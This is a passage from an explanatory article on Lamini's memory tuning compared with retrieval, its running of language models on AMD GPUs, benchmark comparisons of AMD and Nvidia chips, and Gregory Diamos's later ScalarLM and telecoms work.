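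The causes of hallucination are also broader than Lamini suggested. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can get rare facts wrong even when the training data contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a newly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This fits Lamini's point that one pass is not enough to memorise a fact. Kalai and colleagues also accept that a model which only repeated correct text would make no errors.

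But they also blame the way developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. Memory tuning doesn't change that tendency to guess. If a shopper asks about a cheese dip that the chain has never sold, a model trained on 50,000 product numbers may well make up a number for it. A search system can report that it found no match.

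### Compared with looking facts up

Lamini later weakened its case against retrieval. In *Memory RAG*, Zhou announced a search product that did more of the processing while preparing documents, so the model had less to sort through when it answered. She reported 91% accuracy on questions about Wells Fargo's earnings calls, compared with 59% for GPT-4 with OpenAI's built-in retrieval. On database queries for a Fortune 500 company, the figures were 95% and 20%. The 95% matches the accuracy Lamini advertised for memory tuning on the same kind of task, although the new product also used memory-tuned models to check its data.

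These are Lamini's own measurements, and apparently no one independent has compared memory tuning with a well-built search system. Across its announcements, the company's scores for ordinary retrieval ranged from 1% to 59%. The scores evidently depended a lot on the task and on how well the search was set up.

Retrieval has a clearer advantage when facts change, since the grocery chain only has to correct its catalogue. According to its documentation, Lamini's platform couldn't tune a model it had already tuned, so a customer with new data had to start again from the original model. That was tolerable for the SQL customer, whose model took 30 minutes to train on 1,000 examples, but less so for a shop whose prices change every day. With Lamini-1's separate experts, a company could in principle edit a single fact.

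The experts don't offer an easy way to control who sees what. The selector chooses them based on the question, regardless of who is asking. A company could block certain experts for certain staff, but a single expert may hold both confidential and non-confidential facts. Separate adapters for each group of staff would avoid this, but the company would have to retrain a group's adapter whenever it withdrew that group's access to a document.

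The start-up Engram applies a similar idea by training adapters for each team on that team's documents and conversations. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, said in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning* that they were working with Microsoft, Harvey and the note-taking company Notion. They want a model to know a company the way a long-serving employee does, including its priorities and whom to ask about what. Biderman said this could sometimes replace 100,000 tokens of searching and reading with a 100-token answer, but he gave no test results.

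Engram is less interested in exact recall than Lamini was. Lin said that nobody really wants a model to spend capacity on details such as the length of a particular bridge. Biderman expected models to keep using search, and said that facts that change all the time are hard to train into weights. He called deciding what belongs in the weights and what to look up "an unsolved problem".

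## Running on AMD chips instead of Nvidia's

### The GPU shortage of 2023

Lamini trained and ran its customers' models on AMD's GPUs while most of the industry was waiting for Nvidia's. After ChatGPT's success, demand for Nvidia's A100 and the newer H100 exceeded supply. In September 2023 Lamini put the wait for an H100 at 52 weeks. Lamini stood to gain from the shortage because it sold an alternative, but other companies were short of chips too. MosaicML, which helped businesses train models, also looked for other hardware that year. In *Training LLMs with AMD MI250 GPUs and MosaicML*, its engineer Abhi Venigalla gave a "supply crunch" as the reason.

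Software was the main reason buyers hadn't already turned to AMD. Engineers usually write models in PyTorch, a free framework that relies on lower-level software. On Nvidia's GPUs, that software is CUDA, which does the arithmetic, and NCCL, which moves data between GPUs. Neither runs on other companies' GPUs, so a company that changed chips had to replace both and fix whatever broke, while new model designs kept arriving. Venigalla thought most users had no reason to switch unless the rival chip was much faster. In 2023 they had another reason, because AMD's chips were easier to get than Nvidia's.

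### From a janitor's closet to the LLM Superstation

Diamos described the early hardware in a technical post that Lamini published in October 2023. He had struggled with CUDA before and wanted to see whether ROCm, AMD's equivalent, could replace it. At first he found it hard to get ROCm working at all. A professor in the UK eventually supplied pre-release samples of AMD's MI100, and in December 2022 Lamini had one system that ran reliably. AMD then donated two servers with newer MI210 chips. Lamini kept them in a janitor's closet, with added ventilation and soundproofing, before moving into a commercial data centre. When the post was published, Lamini was rolling out 128 GPUs.

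A month earlier, Lamini had announced that it had been "secretly running on over one hundred AMD GPUs in production all year", and even before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. By Diamos's account, Lamini didn't yet have one reliable AMD system when ChatGPT launched. His version is more believable because it is more detailed and less flattering.

The September announcement also introduced the LLM Superstation, a set of AMD GPUs with Lamini's software already installed. Customers could buy one as a desktop machine or a rack of servers, or rent it in the cloud. Lamini said that running Llama 2 70B this way cost a tenth of what Amazon charged, but showed no calculation. CRN's *LLM Startup Embraces AMD GPUs* repeated the figure without testing it. Futurum Group's *How Lamini Optimized LLM Finetuning System on AMD GPUs* called the machine a viable option, also without testing it.

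AMD was a customer as well as a supplier. Its head of AI, Vamsi Boppana, said AMD had installed Lamini on its own GPUs and was tuning models on its code to help its developers. AMD later invested in Lamini and hired Zhou. Each company had an interest in praising the other, so comparisons by outsiders are more credible.

### The layers between a model and the chip

A model reaches the chip through several layers of software. Diamos went through AMD's version from the bottom up:

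| Layer | What it does | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Multiplies large grids of numbers | MI210, MI250 | A100, H100 |
| Driver | Manages the chip's memory and jobs | AMDgpu | Nvidia's driver |
| Runtime | Loads programs, copies data and starts work on the chip | HIP | CUDA runtime |
| Matrix library | Provides fast matrix multiplication | rocBLAS | cuBLAS |
| Communication library | Combines results from several GPUs | RCCL | NCCL |
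| Framework | Turns a model's code into calls to the layers below | PyTorch | PyTorch |

HIP makes switching much easier because it copies CUDA's commands under new names. The command that reserves memory, cudaMalloc, becomes hipMalloc, and an AMD tool makes most of these replacements automatically. PyTorch users don't need to make the replacements at all. Venigalla ran MosaicML's training code on AMD's MI250 without changing it, because PyTorch sent each request for a CUDA chip to an AMD one.

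The communication library matters when several GPUs train the same model. Each GPU processes different examples and calculates its own changes to the weights. An operation called all-reduce then adds up the changes so that every GPU applies the same total. Diamos's group at Baidu had sped up all-reduce for neural networks by having the GPUs pass partial sums around a ring.

Lamini added its own scheduler and server on top. The scheduler extended SLURM, a program that supercomputer centres use to share machines between jobs. It ran each tuning job in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs, so the same container could run on very different machines. Diamos said Lamini had installed it on secure hospital networks.

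The server worked on many users' questions at once, adding one token to each answer in turn, so a short question didn't have to wait for a long answer to finish. Diamos reported 18 milliseconds per token for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. He also said one server could handle 12,800 simultaneous requests and 3.5 million queries a day. Those two figures can't both describe normal use, because 3.5 million queries a day is about 40 a second. If 12,800 requests were always in progress at that rate, each would take more than five minutes. The 12,800 is probably the most the server could accept in a sudden burst.

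### Ten thousand tuned models on one server

Diamos chose the MI250 largely for its memory. Each one has 128 GB of HBM, the fast memory attached to a GPU, compared with 40 or 80 GB on an A100. A weight stored in 16 bits takes up two bytes, so the sums for a typical Lamini server with four MI250s are:

- Total memory: 4 × 128 GB = 512 GB
- One 13-billion-weight model: 13 billion × 2 bytes = 26 GB
- 10,000 adapters: 10,000 × 30 MB = 300 GB

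The model and all the adapters take up 326 GB, which leaves 186 GB for the text the server is working on. The same server could instead hold one model with 200 billion weights, which needs 400 GB. An Nvidia server with eight of the larger A100s has 640 GB and could do either job. The advantage of AMD's chips was that engineers could split a large model across fewer of them.

Holding thousands of adapters makes it practical to tune a separate model for each department or customer. In August 2023 Lamini reported that its users had trained 5,758 models in three weeks. One user had ordered ten and was shocked when they took ten hours to load. With every adapter already in HBM, the server could switch models by changing a few pointers, which record where an adapter's weights are stored. Lamini timed the switch at 2.93 microseconds and announced that this was 1.109 billion times faster than before.

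The slow method in that comparison copied a whole 26 GB model over a 100-megabit network connection, which is slower than many home broadband lines. Lamini said this took 3,250 seconds. Simple division gives less:

26 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^8 bits per second = 2,080 seconds

Lamini didn't explain the difference, but the choice of baseline matters much more. Copying only the 30 MB adapter would take 2.4 seconds, even over that slow connection. An AMD cluster that Venigalla tested later in 2023 had links of 800 gigabits a second, which could in theory deliver an adapter in 0.3 milliseconds. Changing the pointers is about 100 times faster than that.

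The cache didn't speed up training either, although Lamini headlined its post "One Billion Times Faster Finetuning". Lamini also said the cache would save a company with 1,000 users $30 million a year, which is right only if the company would otherwise rent a separate A100 for every user. Still, the cache was a sensible design, because even a few seconds' wait is annoying when an assistant has to use one adapter to write a database query and another to explain the result.

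### Did AMD's software match CUDA?

In the September announcement, Diamos said that with Lamini's software "ROCm has achieved software parity with CUDA for LLMs." Lamini supported the claim with a test of two basic operations on an MI210. Matrix multiplication reached 166 trillion operations a second, or 89% of the chip's theoretical maximum, and copying data reached 70% of the maximum speed.

Those results show that AMD's libraries used the chip well. Lamini didn't run the test on an Nvidia chip, so there was no direct comparison between the two. Lamini also didn't time the training of a whole model. Diamos had helped found MLPerf for this kind of comparison, but AMD didn't submit training results to it until June 2025.

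Training a whole model is a harder test, because the chip also has to do other operations, move data and wait for other GPUs. In October 2023, after MosaicML had become part of Databricks, Venigalla reported in *Training LLMs at Scale with AMD MI250 GPUs* that an MI250 reached 166 trillion operations a second. This happens to match Lamini's figure, but the MI250's maximum is 362 trillion, so it was running at only 46% of that.

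Venigalla also compared the MI250 with Nvidia's A100. On average, the MI250 trained models at 85% of the speed of the 40 GB version and 77% of the speed of the 80 GB version. A few months earlier, with older AMD software, the figures had been 80% and 73%. On paper, the MI250 should have been 16% faster than either. Nvidia's H100 was much faster than all of them.

His other results were better for AMD. A small model learned at almost exactly the same rate on both companies' chips, and he could move it back and forth between them during training with no visible effect. So Diamos's claim of parity was about right if it meant that a model built for Nvidia's chips would run and learn properly on AMD's, but wrong if it meant equal speed. A customer facing a year's wait for an H100 might reasonably have settled for AMD's slower chip.

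The chip research firm SemiAnalysis was just as optimistic at first, and headlined its article about MosaicML's tests *AMD AI Software Solved*. It changed its mind after spending five months on AMD's next chip, the MI300X. In *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) found so many bugs in AMD's public software that they couldn't train models without workarounds. Even with a special version that an AMD engineer built for them, the MI300X managed about 620 trillion operations a second in matrix multiplication, compared with 720 trillion for Nvidia's H100. AMD had advertised a maximum about a third higher than Nvidia's.

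One of the bugs was that PyTorch's usual command for this step still called rocBLAS, the library in Lamini's test, even though AMD had a second library that was faster on the new chip. AMD fixed this after SemiAnalysis reported it.

These findings don't directly contradict Diamos, who was talking about an older chip running Lamini's own software. A team of GPU specialists that supports only a few models can work around most bugs. Patel and colleagues observed that AMD's customers tended to tune their code by hand for narrow uses and got poor performance on anything else. Lamini's customers could rely on its engineers for Llama 2 but would have had more trouble trying something new.

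### AMD and Nvidia in 2026

One MLPerf test, which closely resembles Lamini's business, measures how long a system takes to tune Llama 2 70B with LoRA to a required quality. In the 2025 round, AMD's MI325X matched Nvidia's H200, which was no longer Nvidia's latest chip. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* concluded that AMD was about one generation behind.

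The gap was smaller by June 2026. Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*, reported that eight of AMD's MI355X chips had training times within about 5% of those of eight Nvidia B200s. They work for AMD, but both companies had submitted their times under MLPerf's rules. Training with 4-bit numbers was fast but didn't reach the required quality, so AMD's engineers switched to 8-bit numbers partway through.

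Nvidia still led on large systems. NVIDIA (2026) reported finishing the same test in 0.4 minutes with 512 of its newer GPUs, whereas AMD's own language-model entries used single servers. Nvidia's lead matters less for a company tuning a model on its own records, since one server is often enough.

AMD's results are more uneven when its chips run models for users. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents on both companies' hardware. On the open model Kimi K3, AMD's MI355X delivered more per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 at some response speeds. On another open model, Qwen3.5, Nvidia did more than 20 times better at one response speed when both used the same open-source software. AMD got its best scores with its own program, ATOM, which most AI labs didn't want to use because it lacked features they needed.

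SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of catching up. In July 2026, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) wrote in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD had a great chance if it could manufacture its new systems reliably and give its programmers enough GPUs for testing. They said AMD had not yet shown that it matched CUDA in the automated tests that catch bugs before release. They addressed their advice to AMD's leaders, including Zhou.

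Large buyers are committing to AMD before it fully matches Nvidia. According to Shan and colleagues, Anthropic plans to deploy two gigawatts of AMD's chips, and OpenAI and Meta have deals that give them AMD stock as they buy. AI is also making Nvidia's lead in software easier to overcome. Shan and colleagues used coding agents to find and fix bugs in AMD's software, which they said a team of their size could not have done so quickly a few months earlier.

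### ScalarLM and "superalignment"

After Lamini, Diamos continued to build software for AMD's chips. He presented ScalarLM at the 2025 Beyond CUDA Summit, held by TensorWave, a cloud company that rents out only AMD GPUs. ScalarLM combines Megatron-Core, an Nvidia training program that people had adapted for AMD, with Hugging Face's library of models and vLLM, a popular program for running them. Diamos and his collaborators released it under a CC0 licence, which lets anyone use it for any purpose. In the talk, he showed it training a model with 70 billion weights on one server with eight MI300X chips.

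He designed it for what he called "superalignment". OpenAI had made that word well known in 2023 as the name of its research on keeping AI systems under control once they are much smarter than people. Diamos meant something quite different, a way of training models to reason. His example was DeepSeek R1, an open model from China. The process goes like this:

1. The model receives a question and writes out its reasoning before it answers.
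2. A program compares the answer with the correct one.
3. Training adjusts the weights to make successful reasoning more likely.
4. The updated model answers the next questions, and the cycle repeats.

Most of the industry calls this reinforcement learning. It requires constant switching between running a model and training it, and engineers often use separate programs for the two. ScalarLM puts each new version of the model into use as soon as training finishes. Diamos said he didn't think anything similar existed even for Nvidia's chips, but open-source projects such as OpenRLHF had already connected training to vLLM for reinforcement learning.

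Diamos expected these models to improve "faster than scaling laws", helped by the extra memory on newer GPUs. On his group's 2017 curves, that would mean error falling more steeply as data or computing power increased. The Baidu researchers had found that better model designs didn't make the curves steeper. Reinforcement learning might, since it also changes the training method, but Diamos showed no measurements.

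The method also suits different tasks than memory tuning does. A model can learn to write database queries this way, because a program can run each query and check the result. But the model would never guess Gouda Life's 32-character product number, so it would have no correct answers to learn from.

### Telecoms models and Diamos's current work

TensorWave announced ScalarLM as a product for companies in November 2025 (Harvey, *TensorWave + ScalarLM*, 2025) and now describes it as its open layer for training and running models on any maker's GPUs. AMD has a stake in TensorWave too. AMD's venture arm co-led the June 2026 funding round, which valued TensorWave at $1.55 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center infrastructure startup TensorWave raises $350M* (2026).

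The best-known use of ScalarLM is in telecoms. In March 2026 the GSMA (2026), the trade body for mobile operators, launched Open Telco AI to develop models specialised in phone networks and their technical standards. AT&T contributed models, and AMD and TensorWave provided computing power. In the programme for its July conference, *From Open Telco to What's Next* (2026), AMD credited ScalarLM with showing what such models could do. AMD said the models were designed to beat general ones at specific business tasks, but the programme listed no scores.

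AT&T, AMD and Microsoft announced a larger telecoms model, OTel 2.0, at the same conference. According to TelecomTV's *AT&T unveils new open telco AI model* (2026), the GSMA considered it the best and largest model trained for the industry, though the GSMA runs the project. AMD (2026) said AT&T had trained it on AMD GPUs through Microsoft's cloud service. It is unclear whether AT&T used ScalarLM for this version.

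The telecoms project follows Diamos's old advice to Lamini's customers, except that the operators are sharing their data and models instead of guarding them. He was due to discuss the project at AMD's July conference, and TensorWave's *Acceleration Built For Smarter Spend* billed him as the architect of ScalarLM. His main job seems to be at Relational AI, since MWC Barcelona listed him as a distinguished engineer there in 2026. In April, the speaker list for TensorWave's *Beyond Summit* (2026) put TensorWave's name under his, but it is unclear whether the company employs him or only supports the project.
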